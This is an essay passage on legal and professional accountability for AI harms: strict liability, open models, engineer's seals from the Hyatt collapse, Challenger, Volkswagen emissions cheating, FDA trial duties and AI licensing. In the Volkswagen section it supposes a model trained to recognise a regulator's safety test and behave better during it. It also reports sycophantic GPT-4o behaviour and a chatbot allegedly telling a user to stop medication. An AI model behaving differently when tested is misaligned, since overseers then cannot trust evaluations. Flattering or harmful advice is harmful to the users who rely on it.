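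The best argument for strict liability concerns harm that reasonable care could not have prevented. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents pose to others. If care cannot remove that risk, negligence law leaves the victim of a careful developer to bear the loss, although only the developer hoped to profit from the risk.

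Deven Desai, a professor of business law, traces strict liability to an English case of 1868 in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). Under this rule, a person who keeps something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Desai thinks the rule could apply to a company that builds software meant to stay in an isolated test environment and then loses control of it. One obstacle, he says, is that the activity must not be in common use.

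This obstacle favors commercial products over research, the reverse of the usual pattern. A court could easily find that ChatGPT, with hundreds of millions of users, is in common usage and that an unreleased prototype that hunts for security flaws is not. The rule might therefore apply to OpenAI's research but not to its best-known product. Many American courts also require a serious risk of physical harm, so a company that lost only data would have difficulty relying on the rule.

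People harmed by ordinary chatbots would need strict product liability, the kind Garcia claimed. In October 2026, for example, Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and that this led to her death. As in Garcia's case, they may have to persuade a court that their complaint is about a defective product and not about words.

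Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. Suppose, for example, that 100,000 people use a model, one user in 10,000 causes a loss of $500,000, and the maker must pay for every loss. The expected cost is $5 million, or $50 per user. A company selling access can add $50 to each customer's price and cut off anyone who behaves dangerously. A university giving the weights away would have no customers to charge and no way to cut off dangerous users, so it would probably not publish them.

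The EU's product directive exempts publishers of open models only if they have no commercial activity, and it holds companies liable for the free components in their products. This is better than exempting every open model, because a company could then avoid liability by publishing weights and earning its money from related services. But the directive doesn't help if an unknown person runs a free model at home and harms a stranger. The victim may have nobody to sue unless the publisher was careless or the law requires operators of AI agents to identify themselves.

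Strict liability could also hurt companies that build on other firms' models. Kahn warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. If the laboratory that developed a model had to pay for every injury caused by a pharmacy's chatbot, it would want to control how pharmacies used the model. It might sell its own pharmacy chatbot and refuse to supply small chains. If the law instead made only the deployer strictly liable, those chains would pay for faults they could not find. Allowing the injured person to sue either company protects her best, provided the company that pays can recover a fair share from the other.

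No liability rule can make a company pay more than it owns. Damages from a large enough cyberattack could bankrupt even a rich laboratory and leave thousands of victims sharing its remaining assets. Legislators could require insurance, but insurers may refuse to cover a risk they can't estimate.

### Liability as a reason not to regulate

Some opponents of AI regulation now support liability as an alternative. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees with Senator Hawley that companies should be "liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do", but rejects this as an argument against regulation. He goes too far in calling liability pointless without the right regulation, since the Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada without an AI law. But regulators can act before harm occurs, while lawsuits usually come afterward.

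A regulation can also take away people's right to sue, because federal law can override state law. If Congress passed an AI law that replaced only the safety plans and incident reports in SB 53 and RAISE, the pharmacy's customer would lose no claim, because those laws never gave her one. If the federal law also overrode AB 316 or the states' ordinary rules on negligence and defective products, she could lose the claims she has now. She would get little in return if the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, since bad advice about ibuprofen would never meet that test. Congress could protect her by stating in the law that state-law injury claims survive.

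## What engineering, medicine and computing ask of their members

Lawsuits and statutes mostly affect companies. A licensed profession can also take away an individual member's right to practise, even before anyone is hurt. Structural engineers and doctors have worked under such rules for decades, but people who build AI models are not licensed.

### The walkways in Kansas City

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) reports that the second-floor walkway had hung from the fourth-floor walkway directly above it, which had hung from the roof by six steel rods.

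In the engineers' original, safer design, each rod ran from the roof through both walkways, so the upper walkway did not have to carry the lower one. Havens Steel, the company making the steelwork, found this awkward to build and proposed two sets of shorter rods. The lower walkway then hung from the upper one, on the fourth floor, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's joints. Those joints would have had only 60% of the strength required by the city's building code even in the original design, and they had 31% as built.

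In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals explained why nobody checked the joints. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the firm GCE, said he had expected Havens to design them, which was common practice. But his drawings showed what looked like finished joints and left out the loads Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed he had designed them. Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, points out in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014) that neither side designed the joints, though either could have.

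Duncan had several later chances to find the fault. A technician at GCE asked him about the change in the rods, and he replied that it was "basically the same". An architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and he said yes without doing the calculations. When part of the hotel's roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid GCE an extra fee to check the whole atrium. The firm checked only the roof steel, then reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

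### What the seal did

The drawings had the seal of Jack Gillum, the president of GCE. An engineer's seal is a personal stamp with the legal force of a signature. Gillum told the state's licensing tribunal that he had no authority over the staff at Havens and so could not accept responsibility for their work. His argument sounds reasonable, and it resembles the principle that people should answer only for what they have the authority to decide.

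The court rejected this argument. Under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any of the plans became responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed statement listing the documents he excluded, which Gillum had not done. His duty was non-delegable, meaning he could give the work to someone else but not the responsibility for it. Professional custom could not change this. The court also noted that the law did not require a steelmaker's employees to hold a licence, so if engineers could pass the duty to them, no licensed person would have it.

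Gillum also had more authority than he admitted. Havens had to send its drawings to GCE for approval, and he and Duncan approved them. Gillum could have refused to approve them or withheld his seal.

The seal deals with the many-hands problem by naming one person before anything goes wrong, so an investigator doesn't have to work out afterwards who contributed how much. An engineer who wants to leave something out has to say so in writing, and the owner can then find somebody else to check it. The other parties keep whatever legal duties they already had. Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005) made licensees "personally responsible for the contents" of everything they sealed, though Missouri has since revised the wording.

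Professional discipline also requires less proof than a lawsuit. The drawings specified ordinary steel rods where stronger ones were needed, and the engineers objected that the rods had not failed. The court answered that they could have lost their licences even if the walkways had never fallen, because the offence was "conscious indifference to a professional duty". It added that engineers owe more care when a bad design could do more harm. If people who test AI models were disciplined under a similar rule, nobody would have to prove that a particular omission caused a particular injury, which has been the hardest question in most of the cases so far.

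The licensing board revoked the certificates of Duncan, Gillum and GCE, and the court upheld the revocations in 1988. This did not compensate the victims, because licensing exists to protect the public from the engineer's next project. The board also acted slowly, filing its complaint more than two and a half years after the collapse. AI companies often replace a model sooner than that.

If the pharmacy chain had needed an engineer's seal before offering its chatbot to customers, the engineer would have been responsible for the whole system, including a model that somebody else had trained. That would have given the engineer a strong personal reason to ask the laboratory for its test results. If the laboratory refused, the engineer could have declined to seal the system, or disclaimed responsibility in writing for its answers about medicines. The chain would then at least have known that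 nobody had checked those answers.

The comparison is weaker in two ways. The engineers at GCE could compare a joint's strength with a figure in the building code, but no code sets the share of a chatbot's answers about medicines that may omit a warning. A hotel also stays much as it was when the engineer approved it, but OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour in two days. A seal on a chatbot would therefore have to lapse with each significant update.

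GCE's own procedures required a detailed check of joints like these, and the court used that policy as evidence against the firm. Rechtien concludes that a policy nobody follows may be worse than none. A tribunal could likewise use an AI company's published safety policy as evidence against it if the company had not followed it.

### Challenger and the engineers who objected

Missouri's law exempted manufacturers' full-time employees who worked on their employer's own products. Many American states have a similar exemption, which is one reason most engineers who design cars or rockets do not need a licence. If a state extended its present licensing law to AI, the staff of the large laboratories might well fall under the same exemption.

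The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. In a telephone conference with NASA the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, recommended against launching below 53°F (about 12°C) because they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (about −3°C).

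The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard from most of the participants. George Hardy of NASA said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch but would not go against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol had a veto in practice. Its managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued until they saw that nobody was listening. Then a senior manager, Jerry Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

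In Boisjoly's account, the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, only the four senior executives voted, and the engineers had no part in the decision.

Lund later explained his mistake to the Commission. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. That night, he and his colleagues came to think they had to prove it would fail, and they could not. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get more data about cold O-rings, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were in a similar position.

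NASA's launch director and the two most senior officials responsible for the flight never heard that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, heard only that some people had raised a concern and that it had been settled. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known everything. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

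Everyone at Thiokol and NASA had a formal duty to report critical problems, but only their managers enforced it, and those managers wanted to launch. Safety teams in AI companies are in a similar position, since they can usually advise on a release but not refuse it. A licence would not have given Boisjoly a veto either, and he accepted that managers may decide after hearing an engineer's advice. He might have succeeded if a rule had required that the launch director receive the engineers' dissent along with the company's recommendation. Such a rule would take an AI company very little effort to adopt.

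The engineers deserve little blame, though one could ask whether they should have telephoned NASA's senior officials themselves. The Online Ethics Center considers whether they could have warned the astronauts or rallied colleagues, and finds little that anyone could have done in one night. An AI safety team usually has weeks, and sometimes a board or a regulator to write to, so it has less excuse for giving up after the first refusal.

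### Volkswagen and the engineer who complied

James Liang, a diesel engineer at Volkswagen, helped to cheat American emissions tests instead of objecting. From about 2006, he and others were designing a diesel engine for the American market, but found that they could not make it meet the emissions limits. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*, they instead wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing an official test and reduced its emissions only then. Liang's task was to calibrate the software to recognise the American tests. After independent researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road, regulators began asking questions, and Liang helped to keep up the deception.

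In August 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced a Volkswagen engineer to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000 for his part in the company's emissions cheating. Prosecutors had asked for 36 months and $20,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017). His lawyer said that he was not the mastermind and had followed orders to keep his job and support his family. The judge took account of his help with the investigation but still sent him to prison.

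Not all of his superiors have been punished more harshly. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in May 2025. A former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years in prison. The highest-ranking of the four, who had sat on the Volkswagen brand's development board, received a 15-month suspended sentence. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, has denied responsibility, and illness and an accident had interrupted his case. These people did different things and knew different amounts, so their sentences are not directly comparable, but they show that punishment does not reliably increase with rank.

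Financial liability has not closely matched seniority either. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, agreed to pay the company €4.1 million, roughly 1.4% of the estimated damage of about €300 million. In October 2026 a court ruled that the shareholders' approval of this deal was invalid, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026).

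Nobody went to prison over Challenger, because the Thiokol managers' decision was a terrible judgement but not a crime. Staff who object to a lawful but reckless decision like that one may keep a clear conscience but change nothing. Volkswagen's staff, however, lied to a regulator, and people who carry out an unlawful decision can go to prison even if they are far from the top. An engineer who trained a model to recognise a regulator's safety test and behave better during it would be doing much what Liang did at Volkswagen, and following a manager's request would be just as poor a defence.

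This kind of enforcement doesn't require a new profession, but it works only where the company must meet a legal standard and there is an official it could deceive. Most of what worries AI safety staff, such as a premature launch or a test nobody ran, is more like the Challenger case.

### Medicine: research brings more duties

Doctors and biologists who experiment on people cannot lower their obligations by calling the work research. In American medicine the label adds some.

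The rule goes back to the Belmont Report of 1979, written by a national commission that Congress had set up after scandals over medical experiments. The report, available in full on the US health department's website as *Read the Belmont Report*, defines practice as treatment designed solely to benefit a particular patient, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to general knowledge. A doctor who tries something new on one patient is not necessarily doing research. But if an activity contains any element of research, it should undergo review to protect the people it involves. In most cases, they must also have received adequate information and agreed to take part.

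Medicine separates research from treatment because their aims can conflict. A patient can normally assume that a treatment is meant to help, but a researcher may give someone a treatment partly to find out whether it works. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) calls this separation a "segregation model". It is hard to maintain even in hospitals, where doctors often treat and study the same patients.

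AI companies constantly mix research and product development. When OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on some of ChatGPT's users, it was testing a hypothesis about which version they preferred, but it was also choosing a product to sell. A lawyer could argue that the test was therefore not a search for general knowledge. Belmont's definition of research would have covered Meta's Galactica demonstration more easily, because the team wanted to learn what scientists would ask. The American rules on research apply mainly to work that the federal government pays for or that supports an application to sell a drug or medical device, so a company experimenting with its own money usually falls outside them.

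The Belmont Report says that hospitals should insist on a formal study when a doctor introduces a radically new procedure, to find out early whether it is safe. A company launching a new sort of AI companion for teenagers could likewise study it in a small group whose families had agreed, before offering it to everyone. I think this would be more useful than having a review board approve every change to a chatbot, which I would not want.

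### Sponsors and investigators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also divides duties in a drug trial. The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, starts the trial, and investigators, usually doctors, give the drug to patients.

The FDA's *General responsibilities of sponsors* requires the sponsor of a drug trial to choose qualified investigators, give them the information they need and monitor the work. The sponsor must also make sure that the FDA and every investigator promptly learn of significant new risks. Under the FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators*, each investigator must follow the study plan, control the supply of the drug, obtain consent and protect the patients in their care. The rules therefore divide duties according to what the sponsor knows about the drug and what the investigator can see and do when treating patients.

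Sponsors often hire a contractor to run part of a trial. FDA's *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization* lets sponsors transfer duties to the contractor, but only in writing. A sponsor that transfers only some of its duties must list each one, and any duty not listed stays with the sponsor. Under this rule, Duncan and Havens could not both have assumed that the other was designing the joints. Under a similar default for AI, any safety duty that a contract does not expressly give to the deployer would remain with the developer.

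In the pharmacy case, the laboratory would correspond to the sponsor and the chain to the investigator. The laboratory would have had to tell the chain about the missing warnings as soon as its tester found them, and the chain would have had to watch over the customers. Neither could have used the other's duty as an excuse for neglecting its own.

The FDA can also punish individuals. It can disqualify an investigator from receiving experimental drugs, and its *Disqualification of a Clinical Investigator* (2012) extended disqualification to trials of every kind of product the agency regulates, so a doctor disqualified for falsifying a drug trial cannot run trials of medical devices either. But an AI researcher dismissed for falsifying safety tests could start at a competitor the following week.

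Clinical investigators depend on sponsors for money, as outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access. The rules allow this, but FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators* explains that the sponsor must disclose financial interests that could make an investigator's results less reliable. METR disclosed its free use of OpenAI's models even though no such rule required it, but other evaluators might not.

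The division of duties in drug trials fits AI best of all these precedents, because it was made for products whose risks nobody yet knows. But it relies on the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market, and no American agency has that power over a chatbot outside fields such as medical devices.

### Asilomar and self-restraint

Biologists once limited their own research without any regulator making them do it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments but to let most of the work resume under precautions matched to its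 estimated risk. For the riskier experiments, these precautions included special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

The researchers were responsible for following the agreement, and at first those who broke it risked only their colleagues' disapproval. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the field, turned the conclusions into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. This made the agreement enforceable, because few of these biologists could work without grants.

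Critics have complained that the scientists at Asilomar were mostly judging their own research and left out questions such as biological weapons. Still, they stopped promising work before anyone had been hurt, which few professions have done.

AI researchers have tried to follow the biologists' example. In 2017 a conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met, produced AI principles that nobody enforces. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, but the leading laboratories carried on. Berg's colleagues worked mostly at universities and wanted credit for discoveries, which they could still claim a year later, whereas an AI company that waits a year may lose its customers. Public funders enforced the biologists' agreement, and they could still set conditions for academic AI research, but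 the largest models come from companies that do not need grants.

### Computing's code of ethics

Computing has the principles of a profession but not the powers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid harm, evaluate the risks of the systems they build and take "extraordinary care" over machine learning systems. They should report signs of danger and consider going further if their managers do nothing. Duncan and Liang would both have broken this code.

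The ACM's code can support a member who objects to something at work, but it does little to restrain members who ignore it. The worst penalty is losing ACM membership, which few employers require and no one needs in order to write software.

The ACM had considered a stronger measure, licensing. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, when the ACM was working with the IEEE Computer Society to define the profession. In 1999 the ACM's council came out against licensing. It thought that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable, because nobody yet knew which knowledge or methods ensured that a program was safe. A licence would therefore have given the public false confidence. The ACM withdrew from the joint project in 2000. Supporters of licensing got a national exam in 2013, but fewer than 100 people took it before the examiners dropped it in 2019.

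As a result, nobody in computing can revoke a member's license to practice, as Missouri did with Gillum. When 360 people signed a statement condemning the use of GPT-4chan, its developer faced no other penalty.

### Impact statements

AI researchers do need their colleagues to accept their papers at the major conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, used this to make authors think about harm by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible good and bad effects. Authors of very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. Of more than 9,000 submissions that year, thirteen went to specialist ethics reviewers, and the conference rejected four of those on ethical grounds.

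In the opening lecture at the conference that December, Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech told machine-learning researchers to stop avoiding responsibility by saying that the consequences were for other fields to deal with. He proposed that researchers ask who will use a system, on whom, and what could go wrong when they first sit down to design an algorithm, and that they seek help from people outside the field (Kahn, 2020, *A.I. needs to get real*). This goes further than an impact statement, which researchers can write the night before the deadline, when it is too late to change the method.

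OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, one of that year's prize winners, shows the difference. It discussed the model's biases and energy use, and Kahn noted that the paper Google had told Timnit Gebru to withdraw raised many of the same problems. OpenAI had already begun selling access to the model. The researchers had described the risks honestly, and no conference rule required them to do anything more.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of the 2020 statements and found that they varied widely in how specific they were and in how certain their authors seemed about the effects. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) then analysed 231 statements from the following year, along with the public ethics reviews, to see whether authors thought they could do anything about harmful consequences and whom they made responsible for doing it. Some took on the responsibility themselves, and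 others left it to whoever would later use the work. Widder and Nafus heard the second answer from engineers, and asking for a statement does not stop authors from giving it.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors say whether they have discussed possible harm and, in later versions, whether they have put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. They may answer "no" and give a reason. ICML, another leading conference, has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors who see nothing that needs special mention can paste in two sentences from the template. A checklist is easier to complete than an essay and can still remind people of a test they forgot. The Duke students behind PULSE might have tried more faces if they had filled in a checklist with a question about whose faces they had used.

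Conference rules also don't cover the people with the most power to cause harm, because a company can announce a model on its own website without submitting a paper. If ethics review became burdensome, some of the riskiest work would probably move from conferences to company websites.

### Would a licence work for AI?

The ACM's 1999 objection applies strongly to AI. A structural engineer knows what steel can carry, but nobody can calculate from a model's weights what it will tell a patient. A seal certifying a chatbot as safe would often be a guess, and it might lead customers to check less carefully.

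But Duncan lost his licence because he skipped routine checks and vouched for the results anyway, not because the science was unsettled. An AI engineer can avoid both faults today. The court also said that steelmakers' ordinary staff could copy simple joints from a manual, but joints with unusual loads needed an engineer, so professional judgement was most necessary where the manual gave no answer. Drug trials similarly follow rules for finding out whether a drug is safe when nobody knows.

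A seal for AI could therefore certify less than a structural engineer's does. The signer would confirm that certain tests took place, that the results went to the deployer and the people deciding whether to launch, and that nobody removed an unwelcome finding. If any of this was false, the signer could lose the right to sign. Such a seal would have helped in the pharmacy case, but it would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI had no launch test for it.

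The other common objection is that licensing protects established companies. Suppose a check by a licensed engineer costs $30,000. A laboratory with three million customers would pay one cent per customer, while a start-up with 300 would pay $100 per customer. Students and volunteers could not afford the check, so fewer of them would publish open models. Licensing board members might also be tempted to keep newcomers out of their trade.

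This is a good argument against licensing everybody who trains a model. It is weaker if a seal is required only when a company puts a system to a dangerous use, such as advising patients about medicines. Missouri lets unlicensed people do engineering work if a licensed engineer supervises and checks it, so one signer could be enough for a whole product. Small companies could hire a firm for this, as small builders do for structural engineering. The owners of the Hyatt hired GCE through their architect, and its fee for the entire hotel was $247,500. Researchers who publish a method or a dataset would need no seal, because they don't choose how it is used.

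Such firms would have the same weakness as GCE, since the client pays them and can hire someone else next time. The threat of losing a licence has to outweigh the hope of another contract, and for Gillum it evidently did not. A signer employed by the AI company would be under even more pressure, because a superior could order them to sign, whereas Gillum was president of his firm and nobody there could order him to seal anything. Legislators would have to protect employees who refuse to sign, or require the signature of someone senior enough not to need that protection.
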